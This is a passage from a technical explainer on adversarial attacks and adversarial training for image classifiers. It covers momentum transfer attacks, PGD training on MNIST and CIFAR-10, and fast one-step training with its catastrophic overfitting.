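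Tramèr and colleagues' ensemble-trained Inception ResNet v2 ranked first of 70 defences in the first development round, with an average accuracy of 95.3% against 89.9% for the runner-up. The images were easy, since the network classified 97.9% of the clean ones correctly. Tramèr and colleagues call them an easy subset of ImageNet, but the organisers say they collected new images, labelled them with an existing classifier and checked the labels by hand. Selecting images that a classifier already labels correctly would also produce an easy set.

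After that round, Tramèr and colleagues published the network's weights, so attackers could compute its gradients directly. In the final round the network came 56th, with an average accuracy of 77.3% and only 1.9% under the attack that harmed it most. The drop results from both better transferred attacks and white-box attacks, and the published scores don't separate their effects.

| Defence in the final round | Average accuracy (%) | Accuracy under its worst attack (%) |
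|---|---|---|
| Denoising network (1st) | 95.3 | 11.8 |
| Random resizing and padding before the ensemble-trained network (2nd) | 92.4 | 25.2 |
| Random changes to the image before the ensemble-trained network (24th) | 87.2 | 53.6 |
| Ensemble-trained network alone (56th) | 77.3 | 1.9 |

The averages make all the defences look stronger than they are because they include many weak attacks. Some of these were targeted attacks, and even the best targeted attack produced its target class only 40.2% of the time. An attacker would choose the strongest attack, and the winning defence had lower worst-case accuracy than the defence in 24th place. That defence had the highest worst-case accuracy of all, but it still failed on nearly half of the images under its worst attack.

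The best untargeted attack was iterative and caused errors on 78.2% of images, averaged over the defences, compared with 34.6% for the organisers' FGSM baseline.

### Adding momentum to the iterative attack

Dong and colleagues designed the winning attack, which won the targeted track as well. They describe FGSM, with its single linear approximation, as underfitting the source, and BIM as overfitting it, because it follows every turn of the gradient into peaks of the loss that other networks lack. Their momentum iterative method keeps a running total g of past gradients and follows its signs:

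gₜ₊₁ = μ · gₜ + ∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y) / ‖∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)‖₁

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + α · sign(gₜ₊₁)

The attack starts from the unmodified image with g₀ = 0. The norm ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values, and dividing by it keeps one large gradient from dominating the total. With T steps of size α = ε/T, no pixel can change by more than ε. The decay factor μ sets how much weight past gradients keep. With μ = 0 the method is BIM. The attack transferred best with μ = 1, which adds up all the gradients so far.

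Suppose that one pixel's share of the normalised gradient over four steps is 3, −1, 2 and −1, in some small unit. BIM moves the pixel up, down, up and down, so it ends where it began. The momentum method uses the running total, which is 3, 2, 4 and 3, so it moves the pixel up four times. Dong and colleagues found that successive steps pointed in more similar directions with momentum than without it. They note that this also makes the whole perturbation larger, which may help it to transfer.

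The test images are again the 1,000 that all seven networks classified correctly, so the attack caused every error below. The table shows success rates in percent against networks whose weights the attack did not use, with ε = 16 on a scale of 0 to 255.

| Target | Source | FGSM | BIM | Momentum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v4, undefended | Inception v3 | 28.2 | 22.8 | 48.8 |
| Inception v3, ensemble with two fixed networks | Inception v3 | 11.3 | 7.5 | 15.1 |
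| Inception ResNet v2, ensemble-trained | Inception v3 | 4.8 | 4.1 | 7.8 |
| Inception v3, undefended | Three undefended networks | 45.7 | 72.1 | 87.9 |
| Inception v3, ensemble with two fixed networks | The six other networks | 15.4 | 18.6 | 37.6 |
| Inception v3, ensemble with three fixed networks | The six other networks | 15.0 | 18.7 | 40.3 |
| Inception ResNet v2, ensemble-trained | The six other networks | 6.4 | 9.9 | 23.3 |

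When Inception v3 was the only source network, the momentum method roughly doubled BIM's success rates and beat FGSM on every target. Dong and colleagues also varied the number of steps from 1 to 10. BIM's success on undefended targets gradually fell as the number of steps increased, while the momentum method's stayed high.

Attacking several source networks at once improved transfer even without momentum. Dong and colleagues averaged the networks' logits, the raw class scores that a network converts into probabilities, and attacked the combined classifier. Against the undefended Inception v3, BIM succeeded on 72.1% of images and FGSM on 45.7%. This is good evidence for the overfitting explanation, because an image that must fool several networks at once cannot depend on the peculiarities of one.

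The results also show that the 20 attacks used to test ensemble adversarial training were too weak. The Inception v3 trained with three fixed networks misclassified 24.2% of clean images and 33.4% under the strongest of those attacks, so that attack fooled it on roughly 12% of the images it otherwise classified correctly. The momentum attack fooled it on 40.3%. This comparison is rough because the images differ. Dong and colleagues' sources also included two other ensemble-trained networks, which may resemble the target more than an outsider's networks would. Tramèr and colleagues had gained nothing by combining three sources, so the higher rate came from momentum, the choice of sources, or both.

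A later version of the attack, *global momentum initialization*, nearly eliminated this protection. It builds up momentum with a few large steps before the main attack begins. *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with Global Momentum Initialization* (2022) combines it with image transformations and four undefended source networks, and reports an average success rate above 98.6% on seven networks. Four of the seven are the sources, so even if the attack succeeded on every image against them, it must have averaged at least 96% on the other three, which are ensemble-trained.

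### More iterations in recent benchmarks

Plain BIM still transfers worse than FGSM in current tests with a single source network. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) compared more than a hundred transfer attacks under common settings. The untargeted attacks used a ResNet-50 as the source, ten steps and ε = 16/255, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. Averaged over the twelve targets other than the source, success rates were 28.7% for FGSM, 21.7% for BIM and 33.1% for the momentum method. The best attack that changed only how the gradient is computed reached 75.7%. It searches for images around which the loss stays high in every direction, so that a target with a slightly different loss surface is still likely to misclassify them. An attack that computes gradients on randomly perturbed and transformed inputs reached 90.4%.

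Running an attack for more steps can help or hurt its transfer, depending on the method. *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025) stops momentum attacks after 10 steps because further steps make them transfer less well, but runs other attacks for 200. According to the paper, the usual 10 steps are too few to show what many attacks can achieve. Targeted attacks usually need more steps, and Wang and colleagues give them 300. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) reports that a targeted attack on commercial models that accept both images and text had an average success rate of 69.5% with 100 steps, 85.5% with 300 and 84.5% with 500.

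One of the defended targets in Wang and colleagues' benchmark, an adversarially trained network, misclassified 40.0% of images under FGSM, 39.7% under BIM and 40.6% under the momentum method, so the choice among these older attacks made almost no difference. These rates include any images the network would have misclassified without an attack. The strongest transfer attack raised the rate to 60.9%, while the undefended targets misclassified between 90.6% and 98.8% of images under the same attack.

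## Training on iterative attacks: MNIST and CIFAR-10

The adversarially trained ImageNet networks described so far were trained against only one-step attacks, and iterative attacks that used their weights defeated them. Mądry and colleagues trained on PGD instead, and in 2017 they reported MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks that kept much of their accuracy under PGD and under attacks not used in training. Budgets in this section are on the 0-to-1 scale for MNIST and the 0-to-255 scale for CIFAR-10.

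### The training procedure

Mądry and colleagues used standard adversarial training with PGD attacks from a random start, and computed each weight update from the attacked images alone. For MNIST, PGD took 40 steps of size 0.01 with ε = 0.3. For CIFAR-10, it took 7 steps of size 2 with ε = 8.

The one-pixel example of a degenerate solution shows how a random start helps the attack. The loss is 5 at t = −1, with a smaller peak of 0.2 at t = 0.1. An attack that takes small steps from the unmodified pixel at t = 0 climbs to the smaller peak and stays there, however many steps it takes. An attack that starts below t = −0.1 reaches t = −1 instead, and 45% of uniformly random starts fall in that range. If the weights stayed the same, the chance that ten random starts all missed t = −1 would be about one in 400. Training draws a new start on every pass through the data, so Mądry and colleagues saw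 no benefit in restarting the attack several times within a batch.

On CIFAR-10, the training attack takes seven steps of 2 levels each, so it can move a pixel at most 14 levels, but the allowed range is 16 levels wide. A pixel that starts within 2 levels of one edge therefore cannot reach the other. About one pixel in eight starts that close to the edge opposite the one the attack pushes it toward, so the attack is slightly weaker than the budget allows.

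### Danskin's theorem and its assumptions

A weight update lowers the loss at the attacked image that PGD found. It may not lower the worst loss in the box, because the worst perturbation can change when the weights do. Mądry and colleagues justified the update with Danskin's theorem, a classic result in optimisation. Let φ(θ) be the worst loss within the budget around one image, which is the inner maximum of the training objective. Suppose that the gradient of L with respect to the weights is continuous and that exactly one perturbation, δ*, reaches the maximum. Then

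∇φ(θ) = ∇_θ L(θ, x + δ*, y)

Each training step can therefore find the worst perturbation, δ*, and compute an ordinary gradient with δ* held fixed. This works because small changes to the weights have about the same effect on the worst-case loss as on the loss at δ*.

Real networks break two of the assumptions. Their loss is not smooth, because ReLUs and max-pooling units (which pass on the largest of several inputs) put kinks in it. Mądry and colleagues reply that the kinks occupy a set of measure zero, so training should practically never land exactly on one. The maximisation is also not exact, because PGD finds only local maxima. They argue that a local maximum is the true maximum of some smaller region around it, so the update makes progress against an attacker confined to that region.

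This second reply guarantees little about the rest of the box. In the one-pixel example, t = 0.1 is the worst point between 0 and 1, and training there does not change the loss of 5 at t = −1. The better evidence is that the loss on PGD images fell steadily during training. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) likewise argues that the theorem does not strictly apply but the method works in practice, at least against the kind of perturbation used in training.

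The argument also has a flaw that would remain if both assumptions held. Mądry and colleagues state as a corollary that the gradient at any maximiser gives a direction that lowers φ, even if several perturbations tie for the maximum. Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training*, give a counterexample. A case with two weights shows how the corollary can fail. Let two perturbations, a and b, be the worst ones, with losses

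L_a = 1 + 2θ₁ + θ₂ and L_b = 1 − θ₁ + θ₂

At θ = (0, 0) both losses are 1. The gradient of L_a is (2, 1), so a training step of size 0.1 on a moves the weights to (−0.2, −0.1). L_a falls to 0.5, but L_b and the worst-case loss both rise to 1.1. A smaller step would still raise L_b, in proportion to the step's size. Lowering θ₂ alone would have reduced both losses.

The original proof shows only that φ rises along the gradient. If φ were smooth, it would then have to fall in the opposite direction, but a maximum of several functions can rise in both directions, as |t| does at t = 0. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) explains that making a network less sensitive to one adversarial example can leave it more sensitive to others.

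Latorre and colleagues propose combining the gradients at several adversarial examples. In the example above, one third of a's gradient plus two thirds of b's gives (0, 1), and a step against that lowers both losses. On CIFAR-10, their method made robustness rise faster early in training for networks with smooth activations and no batch normalisation. But ordinary PGD training did better for networks with ReLUs and batch normalisation, a result they say current theory cannot explain. The counterexample therefore removes a theoretical guarantee for PGD training, but does not show that PGD training fails in practice.

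### Many separate maxima with similar losses

PGD training also depends on how close the attack comes to the worst case. Mądry and colleagues studied this by attacking individual test images many times from random starts. In 20 runs per image, the loss rose fairly consistently and soon levelled off. The close clustering of final losses over 100,000 starts, mentioned earlier, was measured on five images in each dataset and appeared in both normally and adversarially trained networks.

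The runs ended at different maxima. The distances between them were close to those expected between two random points in the box, and the angles between them were close to 90°. On the straight line between two maxima, the loss dipped in the middle but stayed well above its value at a random point. Some of the harmful perturbations pointed partly against the gradient at the unmodified image, so a one-step attack would not have found them.

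An attacker can therefore start almost anywhere in the box and reach a maximum about as good as the others. The benefit for training is less clear, because Latorre and colleagues' counterexample requires perturbations that tie for the worst loss, and a box with many separate maxima of nearly equal loss comes close to that. Whether these near-ties slow training depends on how much the weight gradients at the different maxima conflict, which the landscape study did not measure.

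### The conjecture that PGD is enough

From these results, Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no first-order attack, meaning one that relies only on gradients of the loss with respect to the image, will find much higher maxima of the loss than PGD does. If so, a network robust to PGD would be robust to all first-order attacks. They compare this with cryptography, where a system counts as secure if no attacker with a realistic amount of computation can break it. Most practical optimisation in machine learning uses first-order methods, so the conjecture would cover most attacks anyone is likely to run.

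The random starts support the conjecture but cannot prove it, and Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that isolated, much higher maxima may exist. In a box with this many dimensions, even 100,000 starts can miss a region that looks wide in every direction. Suppose, as a simplification, that the starting points from which PGD reaches a higher maximum form a smaller box, 98% as wide as the full one along each of MNIST's 784 pixels. The smaller box fills 0.98⁷⁸⁴ of the full one, or about 0.00000013, so the chance that any of the 100,000 starts falls inside it is about 1.3%. All the runs also used the same algorithm, so they are weak evidence of what a different gradient method would find.

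Maximizing the loss can also miss errors. Suppose one perturbation leaves the true class with a probability of 0.40 and two other classes with 0.30 each. The classifier is still right, with a loss of 0.92. A second perturbation gives the true class 0.45 and a wrong class 0.55, which causes an error with a loss of only 0.80. An attack that maximizes the loss would choose the first perturbation and miss the error. Mądry and colleagues partly checked for this by running PGD on a different loss, taken from Carlini and Wagner, which directly compares the scores of the correct and incorrect classes.

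### Results on MNIST

The main MNIST network had two convolutional layers with 32 and 64 filters and a fully connected layer of 1,024 units. After normal training, it correctly classified 99.2% of clean test images and 6.4% under FGSM. The table shows Mądry and colleagues' results after PGD training, with ε = 0.3 throughout.

| Attack | Gradient computed on | Steps | Starts per image | Accuracy (%) |
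|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 98.8 |
| FGSM | The network itself | 1 | 1 | 95.6 |
| PGD | The network itself | 40 | 1 | 93.2 |
| PGD | The network itself | 100 | 1 | 91.8 |
| PGD | The network itself | 40 | 20 | 90.4 |
| PGD | The network itself | 100 | 20 | 89.3 |
| PGD, targeted | The network itself | 40 | 1 | 92.7 |
| PGD, Carlini–Wagner loss | The network itself | 40 | 1 | 94.0 |
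| PGD | A separately trained copy | 100 | 20 | 95.7 |
| FGSM | A different architecture | 1 | 1 | 95.4 |

The strongest attack computed 2,000 gradients per image, fifty times as many as the training attack, and lowered accuracy by another 3.9 points. With 40 steps, using 20 starts instead of one caused errors on a further 2.8% of the images. The choice of start therefore mattered for some images, although the losses in the landscape study clustered closely. A small difference in loss can change the predicted class of an image near the boundary between two classes.

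Part of this robustness comes from thresholding the input pixels, which suits MNIST. The PGD-trained network used only 3 of the 32 filters in its first layer, and each of the three had a single non-zero weight. Such a filter computes ReLU(αx − β) for each pixel x, which is zero until the pixel is bright enough. If the filter were ReLU(x − 0.4), for example, an attacker with ε = 0.3 could raise a black background pixel from 0 to 0.3 and the filter would still return 0, so the change would not reach the rest of the network. With ε slightly above 0.4, it would. This is consistent with the measured accuracy, which dropped sharply once the ε used in testing rose a little above 0.3. The CIFAR-10 network's accuracy declined more smoothly.

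Mądry and colleagues built such features into networks by hand, without adversarial training, but this did not reproduce the defence. A simple PGD attack fooled the networks on every test image.

The filters also weaken the evidence from PGD when the limit changes. Mądry and colleagues tested the same network with a Euclidean limit of 4.5, which is enough to turn 20 pixels from black to white. PGD found hardly any adversarial examples, and an earlier version of the paper treated this as robustness. In a later version, they report that an attack using only the network's decisions, and no gradients, lowered its accuracy far more. They suspect that the threshold filters mask the gradient. Where a filter returns zero, its slope is zero too, so the gradient doesn't show that a larger change to that pixel would matter. The conjecture concerns only attacks that use gradients, so it could hold for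 a network that other attacks fool.

### Results on CIFAR-10

For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained a simple residual network, whose layers add their output to their input, and a wide one with ten times as many filters in most layers. They trained each on clean images, on FGSM images and on PGD images. The table gives test accuracy in percent, with ε = 8.

| Network | Training | Clean | FGSM | Random step, then FGSM | 7-step PGD | 20-step PGD |
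|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | Normal | 92.7 | 27.5 | 19.6 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Simple | FGSM | 87.4 | 90.9 | 90.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Simple | PGD | 79.4 | 51.7 | 55.9 | 47.1 | 43.7 |
| Wide | Normal | 95.2 | 32.7 | 25.1 | 4.1 | 3.5 |
| Wide | FGSM | 90.3 | 95.1 | 95.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Wide | PGD | 87.3 | 56.1 | 60.3 | 50.0 | 45.8 |

A test with FGSM alone would rank these networks in almost the wrong order. The wide FGSM-trained network scored 95.1% under FGSM and 0.0% under seven small steps within the same perturbation limit, while the wide PGD-trained network scored 56.1% and 50.0%. Both FGSM-trained networks did better on FGSM images than on clean ones. Mądry and colleagues call this label leaking and say that the network overfits to the overly restricted set of images FGSM produces.

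The random first step revealed the weakness of the ImageNet network trained on one-step attacks, but not of the FGSM-trained networks here. It lowered the wide FGSM-trained network's accuracy by only 0.1 points. Mądry and colleagues describe the random perturbation as small, so it may not have moved the image out of the region where the gradient is misleading. A defence that passes this test may therefore still have no robustness. On the PGD-trained networks, the random step made FGSM weaker, as expected if the gradient at the image is useful and the random step wastes part of the perturbation budget.

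Transferred attacks are a better check for gradient masking. The wide FGSM-trained network was 53.7% accurate on FGSM images made on a normally trained wide network, 41 points lower than on FGSM images made with its own gradient. The wide PGD-trained network was, as expected, less accurate when the attack used its own gradient (56.1%) than when the images came from a separately trained copy (67.0%), the most harmful of the six sources.

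Seven-step PGD images computed on one wide FGSM-trained network reduced a separately trained copy's accuracy to 0.0%. The two networks had therefore acquired the same weaknesses, which an outsider could exploit without either network's weights. When both wide networks were PGD-trained, the copy's accuracy under this attack was 64.2%.

The CIFAR-10 result should still be read more cautiously than the MNIST one. Increasing the attack from 7 steps, the number used in training, to 20 lowered the wide PGD-trained network's accuracy from 50.0% to 45.8%, so the attack was still getting stronger after 7 steps. A 30-step attack with the Carlini–Wagner loss lowered accuracy to 46.8%. Mądry and colleagues say that other settings did not lower accuracy significantly, but their table gives no CIFAR-10 result for an attack with many starts, which lowered accuracy by nearly 3 points on MNIST. They call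 the CIFAR-10 robustness significant but "still far from satisfactory".

### The cost in clean accuracy and capacity

PGD training reduced clean accuracy by 0.4 points on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, it reduced clean accuracy by 13.3 points for the simple network and 7.9 points for the wide network. The wide network was also more robust to 20-step PGD, but only by 2.1 points.

Robust classification needs a larger network because the boundary between classes has to avoid a whole box around each image. A straight line that separates two groups of points may still cut through the boxes around some of them. Separating the boxes then requires a more complicated curve, which a small network may be unable to represent.

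On MNIST, Mądry and colleagues began with a network of 2 and 4 filters and 64 fully connected units, then doubled the size of every layer four times, reaching the size of their main network. Small networks could classify the digits after normal training, but after training on PGD attacks they gave the same answer for every image.

The training objective explains this collapse. A network that ignores the image and gives each of the ten digits a probability of a tenth has a loss of 2.3, which no attack can raise. A network that classifies clean digits well but fails under attack can have a far higher worst-case loss. The loss scales in the plots for normally trained MNIST networks run to 150 or more. If a small network cannot be both accurate and robust, a constant prediction therefore gives a lower worst-case loss, although it is correct for only about a tenth of the images.

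On CIFAR-10, the extra capacity showed most clearly in training. The average loss on PGD-attacked training images was 1.11 for the simple network and 0.0218 for the wide one, which correspond to typical probabilities of 33% and 98% for the correct class. According to the 2018 conference version of the paper, the wide network and the MNIST network both classified every attacked training image correctly. Mądry and colleagues take this as a sign that optimisation is not a significant barrier.

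The wide network nevertheless failed on half of the test images under the same seven-step attack. It had enough capacity to fit the training set robustly, so the problem was generalising from training images to new ones. Poor generalisation probably also explains most of its lost accuracy on clean images. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues prove that, in a simple mathematical model of the data, learning a robust classifier can require many more examples than learning an ordinary one, whatever the training algorithm or type of network. A shortage of training images is therefore a plausible cause on CIFAR-10, but the theorem doesn't establish this because it covers only the simple model.

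Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, look for the cause in the training objective. They argue that methods in which the attacker maximises the same loss that the trainer minimises have not produced enough robustness. These methods also suffer from robust overfitting, where robust accuracy on test images falls late in training while the fit to the training images keeps improving. Part of their criticism is that the attacker and the trainer both optimise a substitute for classification errors. The losses of 0.92 and 0.80 above illustrate the gap between that substitute and the errors themselves.

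### Why it worked here and not on ImageNet

Kurakin and colleagues had trained on iterative attacks a year earlier and gained no robustness. They left out most of the settings, so the budget and the share of attacked images below come from their one-step experiments; they probably used the same values here. The two studies differed in several ways, and Mądry and colleagues did not test which differences mattered on ImageNet.

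In *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018) name the random start as a difference between the two attempts and say it made the attack stronger and the defence more successful. But when they trained Inception v3 on PGD with random starts, its accuracy under their strongest targeted attack was 3.9%, compared with 1.5% for the earlier one-step defence, so the random start was not enough on its own.

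Their batches mixed clean and attacked images, which worked better for them than attacked images alone. For MNIST, they report 93.2% accuracy under PGD and 96.0% under transferred PGD. Mądry and colleagues reported the same two figures after training without clean images, so both may have come from that earlier paper. If they are new measurements, the match under PGD would suggest that the share of attacked images is not decisive on MNIST.

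| Difference | ImageNet, 2016 | MNIST and CIFAR-10, 2017 | Evidence that it mattered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset | 1,000 classes, large photographs | 10 classes, small images | Conjecture: neither team separated it from the other differences |
| Start of the attack | Unmodified image | Random point in the box | Tested on ImageNet by Kannan and colleagues: not sufficient |
| Attacked images | Probably half of each batch, at reduced weight | The whole batch | Tested on ImageNet with one-step attacks, where raising the share above half gained little |
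| Budget | Probably random, up to 16 of 255 | 8 of 255 for CIFAR-10, 0.3 of 1 for MNIST | Conjecture: neither team reports varying it in iterative training |
| Capacity | Inception v3 | Several sizes | Tested on MNIST and CIFAR-10, where it mattered; conjecture for ImageNet |

The capacity explanation has the most direct support. Kurakin and colleagues guessed that much larger networks might be necessary, and the collapse of the small MNIST networks shows that a network can be large enough for normal training but too small for PGD training. Iterative training on ImageNet also significantly reduced clean accuracy, as a lack of capacity would. But the CIFAR-10 networks lost clean accuracy too, including the wide one, which fit every attacked training image, so this loss does not show that a network lacks capacity. Testing the explanation would require training larger ImageNet networks on the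 same iterative attack with everything else unchanged.

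## One-step training that works and then collapses

Training on PGD gave networks real robustness but took a lot of computation. Training on one-step attacks avoids most of that computation, but until 2020 the resulting networks had mostly failed under iterative attacks. *Fast Is Better Than Free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) reported that one step is enough if the attack starts from a random point in the box. Networks trained this way kept much of their accuracy under a long PGD attack. With slightly different settings, though, they lost all their robustness within a couple of epochs (passes through the training set). Budgets and step sizes in this section are for pixel values from 0 to 1.

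### FGSM from a random start

The idea came from "free" adversarial training, which Shafahi and colleagues proposed in 2019 as a substitute for PGD training that takes less computation. Free training uses each batch of images m times in a row. Each time, a single backward pass computes the gradients for both the weights and the pixels, so the attack needs no extra passes. Each update to the perturbation is a full step of size ε, and the next update starts from the result, even when the next batch holds different images. Dividing the number of passes through the data by m keeps the total computation the same.

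Each of these steps is an FGSM step, yet the resulting networks resisted PGD. Wong and colleagues noticed that the steps, unlike those of ordinary FGSM training, almost never start from the unmodified image. There is no reason to expect a perturbation left over from other images to be a good starting point, so they guessed that any non-zero start would work.

1. Draw a random change δ for every pixel, uniformly between −ε and ε.
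2. Compute the gradient of the loss at x + δ.
3. Add α times the sign of that gradient to δ.
4. Clip δ to between −ε and ε.
5. Update the weights on x + δ.

This is PGD with one step, and the recommended step size is α = 1.25ε, or 10/255 for a budget of 8/255. It also resembles R+FGSM, which takes a random step and then a gradient step, each of size ε/2. Tramèr and colleagues had trained an MNIST network on R+FGSM examples, with poor results.

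Wong and colleagues trained each variant ten times on MNIST at ε = 0.3. R+FGSM training gave an average robust accuracy of 34.6%, with a standard deviation of 36 points across runs. Drawing the starting point from the whole box raised the average to 72.9%. Also doubling the gradient step raised it to 86.2% and cut the standard deviation to 0.75 points. Doubling the step alone did not help.

A network trained on such a weak attack might seem robust only because of gradient masking. Two small MNIST networks were therefore checked with exact verification by mixed integer programming. At ε = 0.1, this proved 96.8% of test images safe for the FGSM-trained network and 96.7% for the PGD-trained one. Exact verification was too slow at ε = 0.3, the budget used in training, so the evidence there is again accuracy under a PGD attack, which was 88.8% for the FGSM-trained network and 89.9% for the PGD-trained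 one.

### Training times on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

For CIFAR-10, they trained a ResNet-18 on one GeForce RTX 2080 Ti graphics card and tested it with 50-step PGD from ten random starts, at a budget of 8/255. They also used two techniques from competitions in fast ordinary training: a cyclic learning rate, which steadily raises the size of the weight updates to a peak and then lowers it to zero, and arithmetic at partly reduced precision. Every run listed below uses both.

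| Training | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) | Time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the unmodified image | 85.2 | 0.0 | 12.4 |
| FGSM from the previous batch's perturbation | 86.0 | 42.4 | 12.2 |
| FGSM from a random start, α = 8/255 | 85.3 | 44.0 | 12.3 |
| FGSM from a random start, α = 10/255 | 83.8 | 46.1 | 12.2 |
| FGSM from a random start, α = 16/255 | 86.1 | 0.0 | 12.1 |
| Free, m = 8 | 78.4 | 46.2 | 20.9 |
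| 7-step PGD | 82.5 | 50.7 | 68.8 |

The paper calls FGSM training from a random start "as effective" as PGD training, but it compares its 46.1% with the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues reported for a different, wider network under a weaker test. With the same network, speed-ups and test, PGD training scores 4.6 points higher. The one-step result is still remarkable, because training took less than a fifth as long as PGD training and earlier FGSM training had ended at 0%.

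Wong and colleagues reached 45% robust accuracy in 6 minutes with FGSM training, whereas the original PGD training code took 83 hours on the same card. Nearly all of that reduction came from the two speed-ups and the smaller network, with which 7-step PGD training reached 45% in 17.5 minutes. The one-step attack accounts for the remaining factor of 2.8. Each epoch took 25 seconds for FGSM training, 105 for PGD training and 13 for free training, roughly in proportion to their 2, 8 and 1 passes per batch. Free training needed 80 epochs to reach 45%, so it took as long overall as PGD training.

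On ImageNet, one-step training of a ResNet-50 ran for 15 epochs on four such cards, with smaller images in the early epochs. At a budget of 2/255, it reached 43.4% robust accuracy in 12 hours, while free training reached 43.3% in 52 hours. At 4/255, one-step training reached 30.2% and free training 31.1%. Free training kept 3 to 5 points more clean accuracy. It ran without the speed-ups used for one-step training, and reduced precision alone would have shortened it to 39 hours. These budgets are far below the 16/255 that Kurakin and colleagues used for training in 2016, so the result does not show that one-step training could have made their network robust.

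### The collapse, epoch by epoch

Two rows of the CIFAR-10 table end at 0.0%, a failure that Wong and colleagues named catastrophic overfitting. During one-step adversarial training, the network's accuracy under PGD suddenly falls to zero or close to it, though the network still withstands the one-step attack.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion tracked such a run on CIFAR-10, using plain FGSM at 8/255. Training looked successful for more than twenty epochs. Then, around epoch 23, test accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, and test accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. Such networks score about that high on clean images, so the one-step attack was barely lowering accuracy anymore.

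The collapse looks like progress to someone who tracks only clean accuracy and accuracy under FGSM. In experiments by Wong and colleagues, a network saved just before the collapse had 71.1% clean accuracy and 38.9% robust accuracy. The network at the end of training had 85.2% clean accuracy and 0.0% robust accuracy.

PGD accuracy falls to zero on the training images as well as on new ones, so the collapse is easy to detect and, despite its name, isn't a failure to generalise. At the end of each epoch, Wong and colleagues ran a 5-step PGD attack on one training batch and stopped training if accuracy had dropped. With this check, a run with α = 16/255 that would have ended at zero robust accuracy reached 40.4%. Clean accuracy suffers because training stops before it has finished, and was 70.9% in that run. Early stopping is also a less complete fix at larger perturbation budgets. At a budget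 of 16/255, Andriushchenko and Flammarion obtained 22.2% with a random start and early stopping, compared with 30.7% for 10-step PGD training.

Wong and colleagues suspected that the network learns to withstand only changes of exactly +ε or −ε, the only ones that plain FGSM makes. In their tests, PGD attacks on a collapsed network did tend to find harmful changes smaller than ε at many pixels. But PGD training on corners alone succeeded, as described earlier, which is strong evidence against this explanation.

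### What the random start contributes

The explanation of Andriushchenko and Flammarion, mentioned earlier, is that a random start mainly makes the perturbation shorter. After the random draw, the gradient step and the clipping, the typical change per pixel (the root of the mean square) is

r = √( −α³/(6ε) + α²/2 + ε²/3 )

The calculation assumes that the sign of each pixel's gradient is independent of where that pixel started. With α = 1.25ε, 62.5% of the pixels reach or pass the edge of the box and are clipped to it, while the rest stop short. The formula then gives r = 0.89ε, or about 7/255 for a budget of 8/255, whereas plain FGSM always has r = ε. With α = 2ε, the setting at which random-start training collapsed in the table, every pixel ends at the edge, so r is again ε and the advantage over plain FGSM is gone.

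At r = 0.89ε, the sum of the squared changes and the bound on the error of the linear approximation are both 21% smaller than for FGSM.

If a random start helps only by shortening the step, a shorter step without randomness should work as well. Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained with plain FGSM steps of 7/255, stopped early where necessary, and tested at 8/255. Robust accuracy was 45.4%, compared with 36.4% for plain FGSM with the full step and 45.6% for the random start, so the randomness itself contributed little at this budget.

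Random-start training still collapsed, but at a larger budget than plain FGSM training. On CIFAR-10, plain FGSM training worked up to a budget of 6/255 and random-start training up to 9/255. At 10/255, the random-start networks ended at 0%. The limit depends on the data and the network. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, random-start training already ended at 0.0% at 8/255.

The collapse can also occur with attacks that take more than one step. At 16/255 on CIFAR-10, free training ended at 0.0%, and five runs of training on 2-step PGD averaged 9.9% with a standard deviation of 14 points, so some runs collapsed and others did not. Training with ten steps avoided collapse at every budget tested.

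### A penalty on gradients that turn

A shorter step makes the attack weaker, so Andriushchenko and Flammarion looked for a way to keep the full step and make the loss more nearly linear. They measured linearity by gradient alignment, the average cosine that had dropped so sharply when the CIFAR-10 network collapsed:

A = E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎,η [ cos( ∇ₓL(θ, x, y), ∇ₓL(θ, x + η, y) ) ]

Here η is a random point in the box, and the cosine of two gradients is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. In the two-pixel example, the gradient is (1, 0.5) at the unmodified image and (0.6, 0.1) at (0.2, 0.2), so their cosine is 0.96. At (0.5, 0.5) the gradient is (0, −0.5) and its cosine with the first gradient is −0.45, so the first gradient gives a bad direction for a full step.

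Their remedy, GradAlign, adds a penalty for low alignment to the loss on FGSM images:

L(θ, x_FGSM, y) + λ · [ 1 − cos( ∇ₓL(θ, x, y), ∇ₓL(θ, x + η, y) ) ]

The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty and is 0.2 at a budget of 8/255 and 2 at 16/255. The penalty depends only on the directions of the gradients, so training cannot lower it just by making the gradients smaller. Penalties that depend on gradient size worked about as well at 8/255 but worse at 16/255, where penalizing the gradient's squared length gave an average robust accuracy of only 13.6%, with large differences between runs.

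On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, FGSM training with GradAlign reached 47.6% robust accuracy, compared with 0.0% for plain FGSM training and 50.0% for 10-step PGD training. At 16/255, GradAlign reached 28.9% and PGD training 33.2%. Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw no collapse even at 32/255, a budget large enough to reduce clean accuracy to 23%. AutoAttack, a standard set of stronger attacks, lowered the 8/255 results to 44.5% for GradAlign and 42.8% for random-start training, but GradAlign remained ahead.

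GradAlign training is about three times as slow as FGSM training, because lowering the penalty requires computing how the pixel gradient changes with the weights, which means backpropagating through a backpropagation. FGSM training takes two passes per batch, so GradAlign takes about as long as six, enough for PGD training with five steps. At 8/255, 2-step PGD training without any penalty reached 48.4% with three passes per batch. GradAlign therefore had no advantage at 8/255, and it helps only where 2-step training collapses.

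### More noise and no clipping

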